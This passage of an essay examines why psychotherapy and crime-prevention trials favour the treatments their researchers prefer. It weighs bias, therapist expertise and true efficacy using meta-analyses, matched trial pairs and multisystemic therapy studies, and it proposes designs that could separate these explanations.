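Error-checking is an especially innocent way for a researcher's preference to raise the results. Suppose a researcher's therapy appears to have failed, so the researcher rechecks the data, finds two questionnaire items scored backwards, and corrects them. If the same kind of mistake had made the therapy look better, the researcher would have had no reason to search for it. Every correction is right, but the errors that remain tend to favor the therapy. Data dredging is less innocent, because a researcher who searches the data for a significant result and then presents it as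 the original hypothesis should know that this is misleading.

Sound procedures limit some of these problems. Cuijpers and colleagues rated the depression trials on four safeguards: a properly random sequence, concealment of the next patient's assignment, assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received, and an analysis that included every randomised patient. Only 36% of the trials met all four, and their average effect size was 0.62, compared with 0.77 for all the trials.

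### The decision to publish

A researcher can raise a therapy's average published effect by not publishing the trials with the weakest results. If five trials find effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, but withholding the two weakest raises the published average to 0.4. Lilienfeld and Jones point out that a trial can go unpublished either because its authors never submit it or because journals reject it. Presumably only the decision not to submit reflects the authors' allegiance.

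Cuijpers and colleagues estimated how much missing trials may have inflated the results, using a standard method that checks for a shortage of small trials with disappointing results and fills in those that seem to be missing. This adjustment lowered the average effect size from 0.77 to 0.43. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes a similar analysis of 325 comparisons. The average fell from 0.63 to 0.31 after the analysts removed trials that used waiting lists or had some risk of bias, and adjusted for missing results. Neither analysis separated proponents from outsiders, so the reductions show how much these problems may inflate results across a whole literature, and allegiance may account for only part of that inflation.

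Researchers who choose not to publish a trial may not feel they are being dishonest. If they are convinced that a therapy works, they may blame a negative result on the trial, perhaps because recruitment went badly, and see little point in writing it up. Maddox and Berle report that Yoder and colleagues published a plan in 2019 to test directly whether allegiance affects publication. They would rate researchers' allegiance from grant applications and compare how often allegiant and other researchers left negative trials unpublished. Researchers write grant applications before they have results, so a trial's outcome could not influence the allegiance rating. Yoder's team had not published its findings when Maddox and Berle wrote in 2024.

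### Two attempts to trace the path

These routes are plausible, but the bias explanation needs evidence that allegiance works through them. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder, Gerger and colleagues, 2011) looked for such evidence in 79 comparisons of psychotherapies for depression or PTSD. It rated each comparison on six aspects of its methods: the balance of nonspecific factors between the treatments, the balance of specific factors, the treatments' conceptual quality, the number of patients per therapist, randomisation, and the assessment of outcomes.

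They first used these ratings to test whether allegiance predicted results more strongly in trials with weaker methods, and found that it did. This counts against the true-efficacy explanation, because a therapy that researchers prefer for its real superiority should also win in careful trials. It counts less clearly against the expertise explanation, because careful trials are also more likely to balance how well therapists deliver the two treatments, which would shrink an advantage due to skill as well as one due to bias. A breakdown by type of safeguard would be more informative. If the association disappeared when interviewers did not know who had received which treatment, skill could not be the reason, since keeping interviewers unaware does not change how skilled the therapists are.

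The second analysis tested whether any weakness in the methods mediated the association between allegiance and outcome, and found that differences in conceptual quality did. Researchers' preferences were associated with a difference in how well conceived the two treatments were, and that difference was associated with the results. This fits the suspicion that allegiant researchers compare their therapy with a poorly conceived alternative, and the reviewers concluded that allegiance acts as a bias.

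The correlation may also come partly from how allegiance was scored. On scales like that of Falkenström and colleagues, a treatment that a paper merely mentions scores zero for allegiance, and a treatment with little thought behind it will often get no more than a mention. If the 2011 ratings worked similarly, the measures of allegiance and conceptual quality partly overlapped, which may account for some of the path between them. The finding would still identify where the comparison was unfair, but it would be weaker evidence that the researcher's preference caused the unfairness.

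Falkenström and colleagues examined whether therapists' own allegiance could be one way a researcher's preference affects results. All 39 of their trials used a "crossed" design, in which the same therapists deliver both treatments. Advocates of this design argue that each therapist serves as his or her own control, but this holds only for general qualities such as warmth, which help both groups of patients. The design does not control for a therapist's enthusiasm for one treatment or greater skill in it, which help only the patients who receive that treatment.

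Researchers' allegiance predicted the results in these trials. Each extra point on the relative scale from 0 to 3 was associated with a 0.10 increase in effect size (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15), so the strongest preference corresponded to an increase of about 0.30. Yet only one trial, a comparison of two marital therapies, had measured the therapists' own allegiance. Five others had tried to recruit therapists without a one-sided preference, seven mentioned the issue but did nothing about it, and 26 ignored it.

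The reviewers expected researchers' allegiance to matter less in trials that controlled for therapists' allegiance, but they could not test this. In all six trials with some control, the researchers had no preference between the treatments, while in the rest the average allegiance score was 2.1. Without variation in researchers' allegiance among the controlled trials, nobody can tell whether controlling for therapists' allegiance would have weakened the association between researchers' allegiance and results. The published abstract may still seem to confirm the reviewers' expectation, because it contrasts a strong influence of allegiance in the uncontrolled trials with no differential allegiance in the others.

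The study did find that researchers with a clear preference were the ones who failed to check whether their therapists shared it. But four of the six controlled trials came from one group of collaborators, who ran the Sheffield psychotherapy projects in England, so the contrast may partly reflect the habits of one careful team. Falkenström and colleagues recommended that every trial measure therapists' allegiance, for instance by asking them how much they believe in each treatment, how skilled they are in it, and which they expect to work better. Miggiels and colleagues later made therapist allegiance one of the questions in their trial.

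### Lack of skill or a wish to see the rival lose

A defender of the expertise explanation can accept much of this evidence and still reject the charge of bias, since the team may have delivered the rival treatment poorly only because it never learned to do it well. But the estimated difference between the two therapies is equally wrong whether the rival's therapists lacked skill, had too little supervision or worked for someone who wanted them to fail. Lundh and colleagues argue that any such imbalance offers an alternative explanation of why one treatment did better.

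The reason matters to anyone who wants to prevent the error next time. If the rival team lacks skill, the proponent can stay in charge and bring in experts to train and supervise it. If the problem is the proponent's preference, better training removes only one of the ways that preference can raise the results. The proponent can still choose the measures, decide which patients to exclude and leave the trial unpublished, so someone else needs to control those decisions.

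A sponsor who wrongly attributes a proponent's better results to preference, and so bars the proponent from the trial, may lose the person best able to deliver the therapy and then underestimate what it can do. Falkenström and colleagues favour a design in which two equally expert teams each deliver their own treatment in friendly rivalry. They admit that this design can still fail if the lead investigator picks weaker therapists for the rival team. Even when the teams look equally expert on paper, the trial needs some control over whoever hires the therapists.

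To control reporting, Lilienfeld and Jones recommend a public registry in which researchers list their measures before a study begins. A researcher who is determined to get a good result, or merely hopes for one, could still add a measure after registration or combine two disappointing measures into an index that looks better.

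## Studies that try to tell the explanations apart

A study can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. The table gives the predictions for five study designs. Researchers have used the first four.

| Design | Bias explanation | Expertise explanation | True-efficacy explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look only at treatments that work about equally well | Allegiance still predicts the results | Allegiance still predicts the results | Allegiance doesn't predict the results |
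| Separate trials that checked treatment integrity from those that didn't | Weaker association with checks, if teams that check delivery are also more careful elsewhere | Weaker association with checks, if they bring outsiders' delivery up to standard | Same association in both |
| Match trials of the same two treatments by teams with opposite preferences | Each team tends to find its own treatment better | Each team tends to find its own treatment better | Both teams find the same treatment better |
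| Run one trial at sites with different allegiances | Each site favours its own treatment, unless shared rules prevent this | Each site favours its own treatment, unless shared training prevents this | Same result at every site |
| Vary skill and preference independently | Results follow preference | Results follow skill | Results follow neither |

In the first four rows, bias and expertise predict nearly the same results. Those designs are good for testing whether researchers simply prefer the better treatment, but much less useful for testing whether proponents exaggerate their results or get better ones through expertise.

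### Treatments that work about equally well

Researchers can come to prefer the better treatment only if one of the treatments is better. In their 2012 meta-analysis, Munder and colleagues therefore included only comparisons between treatments they regarded as equally effective. These were versions of trauma-focused therapy for PTSD, in which patients work directly on the memory of what happened to them. The reviewers found 29 comparisons in 20 studies, and the effect sizes varied little between comparisons.

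Allegiance explained 12% of the variance in the results, which it should not have done if true efficacy were the whole explanation. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, a little above the average of 0.262 in the 2013 overview by Munder and colleagues. But the effect sizes varied so little that 12% of their variance is a small amount. If their standard deviation was 0.3, for example, a team one standard deviation more allegiant than average would get a result about 0.10 higher.

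The true-efficacy explanation could still be right, because therapies that are equal on average may differ in some comparisons. Perhaps some versions of trauma-focused therapy are slightly better and researchers have noticed. The low variation makes this unlikely, although modest differences are easy to miss in small trials.

Another objection is that the results may have influenced the allegiance scores. Munder and colleagues rated allegiance from the published reports, and authors who have just seen one therapy do better by luck may describe it more warmly. Maddox and Berle note that Leykin and DeRubeis raised this problem, and that Berman, Miller and Massman had looked into it in 1985. Berman's team compared the signs of allegiance in researchers' current papers with those in their earlier ones and found no significant difference, so researchers' preferences seem fairly stable.

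This test doesn't count against the expertise explanation, since two therapies that are equally effective on average across all teams can still produce different results when a single team delivers both. Munder and colleagues concluded that allegiance is a causal factor and a threat to the validity of treatment comparisons. The causal claim is reasonable, but their data do not show whether the cause is the researchers' preference or their skill. They based their argument for bias on other research into the influence of researchers' preferences.

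### Trials with and without an allegiant author

Dragioti and colleagues compared trials with and without an allegiant author within each of their 30 meta-analyses. They pooled each group of trials and calculated its odds ratio, which is the odds of a good outcome with the therapy divided by the odds in the comparison group. They then divided the odds ratio for trials with an allegiant author by the odds ratio for those without one. The resulting relative odds ratios averaged 1.31 across the meta-analyses.

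If 30% of patients recover in the comparison group and the therapy's odds ratio is 2 in trials without an allegiant author, about 46% of the therapy patients in those trials would recover. With an allegiant author, the odds ratio would be 2.62 (2 × 1.31), and about 53% would recover. In standard deviations, the average advantage of the allegiant trials is about 0.15 (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28).

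Comparing trials within a meta-analysis also limits how much of the difference in results true efficacy can explain, because both sets of trials test the same broad type of therapy and measure the same outcome. True efficacy could still explain some of it, since a meta-analysis can include different versions of a therapy.

The researchers then divided the trials in several ways. The most relevant results are these:

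| Trials | Meta-analyses | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment integrity assessed | 9 | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |
| Treatment integrity not assessed | 28 | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |
| Author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 6 | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| Author developed the therapy | 30 | 1.36 | 1.07 to 1.72 |
| Weaker signs of allegiance | 8 | 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
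| Allegiant author listed first or last | 30 | 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Allegiant author listed elsewhere | 20 | 1.58 | 1.00 to 2.47 |

The first two rows have attracted the most interest because the association seems to vanish when someone checks how therapists deliver the treatment. But the intervals overlap a good deal. If the two groups are roughly independent, the ratio of 1.54 to 0.99 has a confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A different method of averaging gives closer figures, 1.29 and 1.05.

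Dragioti and colleagues also entered six trial characteristics into one regression, and only the assessment of integrity was significant (P = 0.042). If none of the six mattered, at least one would still reach a P value this low by chance about 23% of the time, so the finding is promising but not established.

If the difference is real, expertise can explain it. A team that has to show that its therapists delivered a therapy properly will train them until they can. Outsiders then become as skilled as the proponents, whose advantage disappears.

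Someone who favours the bias explanation could answer that teams which check integrity are more careful in general, so their preferences have less room to affect measurement and analysis. Dragioti and colleagues' ratings of trial quality give this answer little support. The relative odds ratio was 1.54 (0.87 to 2.74) in the high-quality trials and 0.53 (0.18 to 1.58) in the low-quality ones. These intervals are too wide to show that better trials have a larger association, but they don't show the smaller association that *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* found in the better trials of a different set.

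Few of these trials included a rival psychotherapy that an allegiant team could neglect, so a check on delivery would mainly have affected how well therapists delivered the therapy itself. This also suggests that expertise explains the result slightly better than bias does.

It isn't a strong claim, though. A relative odds ratio of 1.54 corresponds to about 0.24 standard deviations. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome. At that correlation, proponents' therapists would have to be 1.4 standard deviations more competent than outsiders' to produce that advantage. Dragioti and colleagues also rated how well therapists had delivered the treatment, and found that the association was about as large with high-quality delivery (1.48) as with low-quality delivery (1.61). But a trial could earn the "high" rating if its therapy beat a placebo, so the rating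 partly measures success.

Dragioti and colleagues suggested that allegiance may work through therapists' adherence and competence, which is more or less the expertise explanation. But they also described allegiance as similar to optimism bias, an unwarranted belief in new treatments. If patients improved more because their therapists were better, the belief was warranted for those patients, though perhaps not for patients treated elsewhere.

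Allegiance and expertise could each explain the ratio of 2.39 for programme developers who also trained or supervised the therapists, and the increase from 1.36 could be due to chance. The group with weaker signs of allegiance, which included authors who trained or supervised therapists but hadn't developed the therapy, had a ratio below 1. If good teaching were enough to raise results, that ratio should have been above 1, but its interval is wide enough that the true ratio could be.

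The last two rows of the table allow a test that Dragioti and colleagues did not discuss at length. A paper's first and last authors usually have the most control over its analysis and writing. If bias enters there, the association should be larger when the allegiant researcher is listed first or last. It was smaller, at 1.25, against 1.58 when the allegiant researcher was in the middle of the list. A middle author with an allegiance may well be the expert whom the team brought in to train the therapists. The difference is well within the range of chance, so this is only a hint in favour of expertise, but a larger sample could make it a useful test.

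Some authors whom Dragioti and colleagues classed as non-allegiant may have been former students or colleagues of the programme developer. They would share some of the developer's skill and loyalty, so counting them as outsiders would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Teams with opposite preferences

Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, found 19 pairs of trials in which both trials compared the same two psychotherapies for the same disorder, but the two teams preferred different therapies. If one therapy is better, it should tend to win whichever team runs the trial. Zimmerman and Marcus counted a pair as suggesting allegiance bias if both teams found their preferred therapy superior, or if one team did and the other found a tie.

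Ten of the 19 pairs fitted this pattern. In *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, the dissertation behind the paper, Zimmerman (2021) divided the pairs into seven strong matches and 12 weak ones. The pattern appeared in five of the strong matches and five of the weak ones. For a minority of pairs, a real difference between the therapies seemed to be the better explanation.

Some pairs would fit the pattern even if allegiance made no difference. Suppose each trial is equally likely to end in a win for the first therapy, a win for the second, or a tie. A pair then has nine possible combinations of results, and three of them count as bias: both teams find their own therapy better, or either team does while the other finds a tie. A third of pairs would therefore fit the pattern by chance. Other probabilities give a lower share, as long as both trials in a pair have the same chances.

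On that basis, about six of the 19 pairs would show the pattern by chance, and ten or more would show it about one time in 15. Among the seven strong matches, five or more would show it by chance about one time in 22. This is moderate evidence that something about the team affects the result. Zimmerman and Marcus called allegiance biases "ubiquitous", which is too strong, since nine of the 19 pairs did not show the pattern.

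Zimmerman measured allegiance better than many earlier studies did. He rated it by searching the web for information about the researchers, so his ratings did not depend only on papers they might have written after seeing their results.

Two honest teams could produce the same pattern if each is more skilled in its own therapy. So the "bias" in the decision rule covers skill in the favoured therapy, inexperience with the rival, and a preference that distorts the reporting.

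Matched pairs could still help to separate these explanations, because reviewers can compare how the same therapy does with its advocates and with its rivals. Suppose therapy A's patients improve by 1.0 standard deviation in a trial run by A's advocates, and by 0.7 in one run by B's advocates. If both teams measured improvement accurately, either A's advocates delivered the therapy unusually well or B's advocates delivered it unusually badly. A third trial, run by a team with ordinary training and no preference, would show which was more likely. If its therapy A patients improved by 0.7, A's advocates probably have a real advantage in delivering the therapy, whereas an improvement of 1.0 would mean that B's advocates probably neglected it. The patients would have to be similar across all three trials.

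The choice of outcome also matters. The count of ten pairs uses each trial's conclusion about the two therapies, which leaves some room for interpretation. One team may call a small difference a tie while another calls it a promising advantage. Zimmerman also compared the size and statistical significance of the differences after treatment. Skilled therapists can change patients' scores but not how generously researchers describe them, so if a preference shows up more strongly in the conclusions than in the data, skill can't explain the excess.

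### One trial with rival investigators

The trial by Wilson and colleagues compared three treatments for binge eating: interpersonal psychotherapy, a guided self-help form of CBT, and behavioural weight loss treatment. Investigators at the two sites had different allegiances but got similar results. With both sites combined, interpersonal psychotherapy and guided self-help did better than weight loss treatment two years later.

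Maddox and Berle cite this trial as one in which allegiance had no apparent effect, but it was too small to rule out an effect of ordinary size. According to the grant record on Grantome, the plan was for 210 participants at two treatment sites, or about 35 for each treatment at each site. With groups that small, the difference between two treatments would have to vary by about 0.66 standard deviations between the sites for the variation to be statistically significant. Suppose that each site gave its own treatment an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, the average Dragioti and colleagues found. The sites would then differ by 0.30, and the trial would detect this only about one time in seven.

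The plan also included a third site to coordinate the data and oversee both assessment and treatment. Overseeing assessment would limit bias in the measurements, and overseeing treatment would reduce differences in skill. Wilson and colleagues found no differences between individual therapists' results in interpersonal psychotherapy or guided self-help. If training had made the therapists about equally good, the expertise explanation would predict no difference between the sites either.

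Wilson and colleagues concluded, more narrowly than Maddox and Berle, that allegiance bias does not necessarily occur in well-controlled trials with appropriate therapist training. That seems right, and it is useful for anyone planning a trial. Someone whose trial has both shared training and shared assessment doesn't much need to know which of them prevents the bias.

### Reviews with null or mixed results

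Maddox and Berle looked for an association between researchers' allegiance and results in trials of cognitive processing therapy, a PTSD treatment that Resick developed in the late 1980s. They found 20 trials with 3,036 participants. In the 17 trials with an active comparison treatment, each extra point of allegiance towards cognitive processing therapy was associated with an increase of 0.07 in its effect size, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.19.

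They concluded that there was no evidence of undue influence from allegiance, and that this gives confidence in the therapy's benefits. They also warned that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and this warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. A trial one standard deviation (1.65 points) above the average allegiance score would have an effect size about 0.12 higher on the central estimate, and up to 0.31 higher at the top of the interval. An association of the usual size falls well within that range.

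The allegiance scores were also low and close together. Many papers gave too little information about supervision or training to answer every item on the scale, and Maddox and Berle scored missing answers as zero. This probably made the teams look more alike than they were, which would make any association harder to find.

Their scale, like other text-based scales, could not have separated bias from expertise. A treatment gained a point if an author had developed or advocated it, but it could also gain points for its therapists' training and supervision, and it lost a point if the supervisor was not a recognised expert. If the association really is absent from these trials, that is evidence against both explanations, at least for this therapy.

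Maddox and Berle had to explain why their result differed from that of Munder and colleagues, who also studied treatments for PTSD. Only two of the 20 studies in the 2012 meta-analysis involved cognitive processing therapy, and Maddox and Berle suggest that the therapy's structured manual may keep proponents from getting better results with it. This would make sense if expertise were the cause, because a good manual lets outsiders deliver a therapy almost as well as its developer. But a manual does not control the choice of measures or the decision to publish, so the explanation is less plausible if the bias lies there.

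Maddox and Berle also describe a 1995 reanalysis by Gaffan and colleagues of trials of cognitive therapy for depression. In studies from before 1987, allegiance predicted about half the variation in outcome, but in more recent studies the association was no longer strong. Thase had expected the association to fade as a therapy became established. Outsiders may have caught up in skill as training spread, but trial methods improved over the same years, so a reduction in bias can also explain the change.

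The 2025 review of humanistic therapies, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, addressed the question more directly by measuring allegiance and treatment quality in the same 50 studies. Humanistic therapies emphasise empathy and the patient's own experience. The reviewers expected these therapies to do worse in studies where researchers favoured the other treatment, and in studies where the humanistic treatment was of low quality.

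The reviewers tested each idea on five outcomes. Allegiance was significant for two, symptoms at follow-up and interpersonal problems. The humanistic treatment's bona fide status was significant only for interpersonal problems, for which there were just nine studies. The reviewers concluded that there was no clear evidence that either factor mattered.

When researchers were allegiant against humanistic therapy, it did worse than the other treatments by about 0.32 standard deviations at the end of treatment. When they showed no clear allegiance against it, the disadvantage was only about 0.13. At follow-up, the figures were 0.37 and 0.16. The disadvantage shrank by more than half at both points, although only the reduction at follow-up was significant. The reviewers acknowledged that they had limited power. Because the review couldn't reliably detect the loss of half an effect, it should not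 be read as showing that allegiance is harmless.

For symptoms at the end of treatment, the estimates for treatment quality were smaller. Humanistic therapies that were not clearly bona fide did worse by about 0.12, and those without evidence of adherence did better by 0.05. Neither difference was significant. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that allegiance played a larger role than treatment quality.

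But the reviewers analysed each factor in a separate regression, so they did not test whether allegiance still predicted outcomes among treatments of equal quality. Allegiance and bona fide status were also associated (p = 0.01), perhaps partly because of how they were defined. A treatment needed two of five features to count as bona fide, and two of the five were that the author mentioned the approach on a personal website and had other publications about it. Those features indicate allegiance at least as much as quality. A fairer test would keep only the features of the treatment itself and enter them in the same regression as allegiance.

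The most recent review also had mixed results. Braus and colleagues reported a role for allegiance in trials of systemic therapy with children and adolescents, but in trials with adults they pointed instead to the risk of bias in the trials' methods.

One would expect these mixed results if the association is modest and depends on the therapy, the period and the comparison treatment. With 20 or 50 trials and a rough measure of allegiance, some reviews will find such an association and others will miss it.

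### Varying skill and preference independently

None of these studies could compare skilled researchers who have no preference with unskilled ones who have a strong preference. In practice, skill and preference go together. Lundh and colleagues suggest that a researcher's enthusiasm for a treatment may itself affect how well therapists deliver it.

An experiment could separate the explanations by having some people deliver the therapy and others evaluate it. Investigators would randomly assign patients to receive the therapy from proponents' therapists, the same therapy from outsiders' therapists, or a comparison treatment from its own experts. Neutral interviewers would collect a wide range of measures from every patient. A team of proponents and a team of outsiders would then each receive the full data and, without seeing the other's work, choose the measures, analyze the data and write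 a report.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which proponents report an effect size of 0.60 and outsiders report 0.30. Both groups test the same therapy on similar patients, so the therapy's true efficacy cannot contribute to the gap.

| Who delivers the therapy | Who analyses and reports | Skill explains the whole gap | Bias explains the whole gap | Skill explains 0.20 and bias 0.10 |
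|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents | Proponents | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Proponents | Outsiders | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Outsiders | Proponents | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ordinary trials provide data for only the first and last rows, which are the same whichever explanation is right. Data for the middle rows would show which one is right.

The experiment would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 between the two ways of delivering the therapy, investigators would need about 175 patients in each of those groups. For a difference of 0.15, they would need about 700. Both teams would analyse data from the same patients, so the second half of the design would cost little extra. The investigators would also need many therapists on each side, because otherwise one or two gifted therapists could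 produce the whole difference.

The design would not test whether proponents leave disappointing trials unpublished, since everyone would know that this trial existed. It also would not separate the skill of the proponents' therapists from their enthusiasm. That is acceptable if enthusiasm helps patients recover, but not if it only leads them to give more cheerful answers. The latter possibility is a reason to include some measures that do not rely on patients' own reports, such as days off work.

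Nobody appears to have run such a trial. The closest designs put proponents of each treatment in charge of delivering it. In a 2018 trial with 126 participants, Sloan and colleagues compared cognitive processing therapy with written exposure therapy, and established experts in each treatment supervised its delivery. Maddox and Berle recommend this trial as a model. Because the design balances both skill and loyalty between the two groups, it can't show whether skill or loyalty skewed the earlier trials.

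A cheaper study could use existing trials. It could start with Zimmerman and Marcus's pairs, if the original teams still have recordings of their sessions and will share both the recordings and their data. Raters who did not know which team had made a recording could score the therapists' competence in both treatments, and an independent analyst could recalculate the results using every measure. If each team's therapists were clearly better at their own therapy, and the recalculated results still favoured that therapy, skill would be the more likely explanation. If the therapists were equally good at both, and the advantage of each team's own therapy shrank in the independent analysis, the evidence would point to bias.

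## The same dispute over crime-prevention programmes and repeated psychology experiments

Criminologists argue about the same pattern in crime-prevention programmes, which tend to look more effective when their developers take part in the evaluation. The "high fidelity" view, which corresponds to the expertise explanation, is that developers make sure staff deliver the programme properly, so it really does prevent more crime. The "cynical" view, which corresponds to the bias explanation, is that developers bias the evaluation in the programme's favour.

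Petrosino and Soydan (2005) reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses, 12 of which had tested whether the evaluator's influence over the treatment affected the results. In 11 of the 12, effects were larger when evaluators were influential or involved. If the meta-analyses were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, 11 or more would show this pattern about 3 times in 1,000. Some of them probably drew on the same trials, which weakens this evidence, but chance is still a poor explanation. Petrosino and Soydan also analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes for individual offenders. Programme developers who tested their own programmes reported large reductions in reoffending, while independent evaluators found essentially none. Like the allegiance scores in psychotherapy, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of developers' skill from the effect of their preference for the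 programme.

Reviewers have found similar patterns in schools. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* links the programme developer's involvement to larger reductions in bullying, and offers both allegiance and expertise as explanations. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* reports significantly smaller effects from independent evaluators, and in its 2025 update their studies again had the smallest average effect, 0.055 standard deviations. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern for educational programmes, and unreported failures are one possible cause.

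If the high-fidelity view is right, programmes should also do better when someone checks how staff deliver them. The evidence conflicts. DuBois and colleagues (2002) found effects about three times as large in programmes that monitored delivery. Durlak and DuPre (2008), after reviewing more than 500 studies, concluded that well-delivered programmes have two to three times the effect of badly delivered ones. But in the earlier school-exclusion review, the programmes without monitoring had significantly larger effects. Perhaps the teams that monitored delivery also ran stricter trials, which tend to find smaller effects.

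Policing doesn't fit the pattern. Across 42 evaluations of strategies such as concentrating patrols on crime hot spots, effects were no larger where the evaluator had helped to design the strategy or solve problems in carrying it out. This counts equally against the cynical view and the high fidelity view, which also predicts larger effects when an expert is closely involved.

### Multisystemic therapy in America and elsewhere

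Multisystemic therapy is a useful test case because both its developers and outsiders have tried it many times. Therapists visit the families of young people with serious behaviour problems and work on whatever seems to contribute to them, such as the parents' discipline, the teenager's friends or trouble at school.

Curtis, Ronan and Borduin (2004) pooled the early trials and found an average effect size of 0.81 where graduate students delivered the therapy under the programme developers' supervision, and 0.26 where therapists from community services delivered it. Borduin is one of the developers, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drop. The developers had also taken part in nearly all the early trials, so their interest in a good result was probably much the same in both groups. The drop is therefore some evidence for the high fidelity view, although the two groups of trials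 also differed in other ways.

Later trials involved more independent teams. Littell, Pigott and colleagues (2021), in *Multisystemic Therapy® for social, emotional, and behavioural problems in youth*, collected 23 randomised trials covering 3,987 families. Programme developers ran 13 of them, all in the United States. Independent teams ran the other ten, three in the United States and seven in Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In the American trials, the therapy roughly halved the odds that a young person was in a placement away from home a year later (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.84). If 40% of the comparison group were in a placement, about 26% of the therapy group would be. According to the Campbell Collaboration's summary of the review, the therapy also reduced arrests or convictions in the United States, but neither benefit appeared in other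 countries.

The cynical view has some support here. Littell and colleagues judged 52% of the trials to be at high risk of bias from selective reporting, and 43% to be at high risk of bias from systematically leaving out cases. The American trials led by programme developers had higher risks of bias than the independent trials abroad.

But the countries also differed in what the comparison groups received, and this may matter more. Most trials compared the therapy with usual services, and young Americans in the comparison group typically got little contact and few services. The other countries had stronger public health and social services, and their comparison groups had fewer placements and arrests. Equally good therapy could therefore show a benefit only in the United States. The reviewers found that the country explained the differences in results better than the evaluators' independence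 or the risk of bias did.

In *Evaluation of multisystemic therapy pilot services*, the protocol for a large English trial, Fonagy, Butler and colleagues (2013) noted that results for the therapy outside the United States had been mixed, especially without the programme's developers, and that usual services differ between countries. The trial randomised 684 young people at nine centres to the therapy followed by usual services or to usual services alone (*Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour*). Fonagy's team later reported that 13% of the therapy group and 11% of the comparison group were in a placement after 18 months, which is not a significant difference. Because only 11% were in a placement under usual services, the therapy had little room to lower the rate. *Letting Work What Works*, a 2025 meta-analysis of Dutch programmes, also found no evidence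 that multisystemic therapy reduces offending in the Netherlands.

The independent American trials are especially informative because they change the evaluator but not the country. *Mental Illness and Juvenile Offenders* reports that one of them, by Timmons-Mitchell and colleagues (2006), found significantly fewer rearrests in an ordinary mental health service. This favours the explanation based on usual services. But three trials are not many, and no programme developer has run a trial abroad, so nobody knows whether a developer would have got better results there than the outsiders did.

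Trials with sound methods also disagree. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Multisystemic Therapy (MST)* (2020) judged only seven trials to be well conducted. Three found large reductions in crime. In one of these, 26% of the therapy group and 71% of the comparison group were arrested. The other four trials found no significant effect.

Defenders of the high fidelity view can point to studies of therapists' adherence. *The Influence of Therapist Adherence on Multisystemic Therapy Treatment Outcome for Adolescents* (Nuntavisit and Porter, 2025) cites several randomised trials in which closer adherence predicted less antisocial behaviour. In adult psychotherapy, by contrast, adherence had no clear association with outcome. The difference may arise because, in multisystemic therapy, the young person's parent or carer rates the therapist's adherence, using a 28-item questionnaire. A parent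 whose child has calmed down will probably think better of the therapist, so the child's improvement may partly explain a high adherence rating.

### Eisner's case for the cynical view

Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that the evidence does not rule out the cynical view that conflicts of interest inflate results. If they do, nobody can tell how well a programme works without knowing how much its results are inflated. Research money would flow to the fields with the most exaggerated results, and new researchers would have an incentive to exaggerate theirs.

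He set out four programmes that had looked good in their developers' studies but not in independent trials. One of these, Reconnecting Youth, is a group programme for young people at high risk of using drugs. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm was greater when staff delivered the programme more faithfully. A lack of skill can't explain that result, since more skilful staff would apparently have done more harm. But the original study's design, rather than its developers' preference for the programme, may explain its better result. The study was not randomised, and people refused the programme much more often than they refused to join the comparison group.

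Another of the four gives the high fidelity view more support. The original trials of Project ALERT, a school programme against drug use, found that it made children less likely to start smoking cigarettes or marijuana. St. Pierre and colleagues (2006) found no impact when adults and teenagers hired from outside the schools delivered it. But a year later they reported that it had worked in groups whose adult leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This fits the idea that delivery matters, though searching through the leaders' traits after a disappointing result can also turn up differences by chance.

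Comparisons like these change the delivery and the evaluator together. Eisner's earlier paper, *What Evidence for Prevention?* (2007), avoids that problem by reanalysing a Swiss trial with 1,423 children in 84 school classes. Some classes got a life-skills course at school, some children's parents got a self-help version of the parenting programme Triple P, some got both and some got neither. The research team announced in a press release that the children who took part were less aggressive and hyperactive, felt healthier and smoked less.

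Eisner used the team's published averages to calculate how much each group had improved from before the programmes to five months afterwards. Across 27 comparisons with the group that got neither programme, the average effect size was −0.04, so the children in the programmes did very slightly worse. Fifteen comparisons favoured the group without a programme, ten favoured a programme and two showed no difference. One result in each direction was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. He could not check the claim about smoking because the reports included no figures from before the programmes.

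He suspected that the team had misread its statistics. This kind of analysis tests whether the groups differ overall, whether children change over time, and whether some groups change more than others. Only the last result indicates whether a programme worked. Children who grow calmer with age will produce a significant change over time even if the programme is useless.

The results also depended on who rated the children's behaviour. Eisner's behaviour figures average about +0.11 for parents' ratings and −0.13 for teachers'. The one significant benefit was a fall in behaviour problems of 0.38 standard deviations, as rated by parents who had received only Triple P. These children's teachers saw no change (−0.01). The children may have improved only at home, but parents who have just completed a course on difficult behaviour may also be more inclined to see improvement.

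Eisner and the Swiss team reached opposite conclusions about the same children and lessons, so differences in delivery can't explain the disagreement. The case shows that analysis and reporting alone can turn a null result into a success. It is weaker evidence about programme developers, because other people had created both programmes and the error may have been honest.

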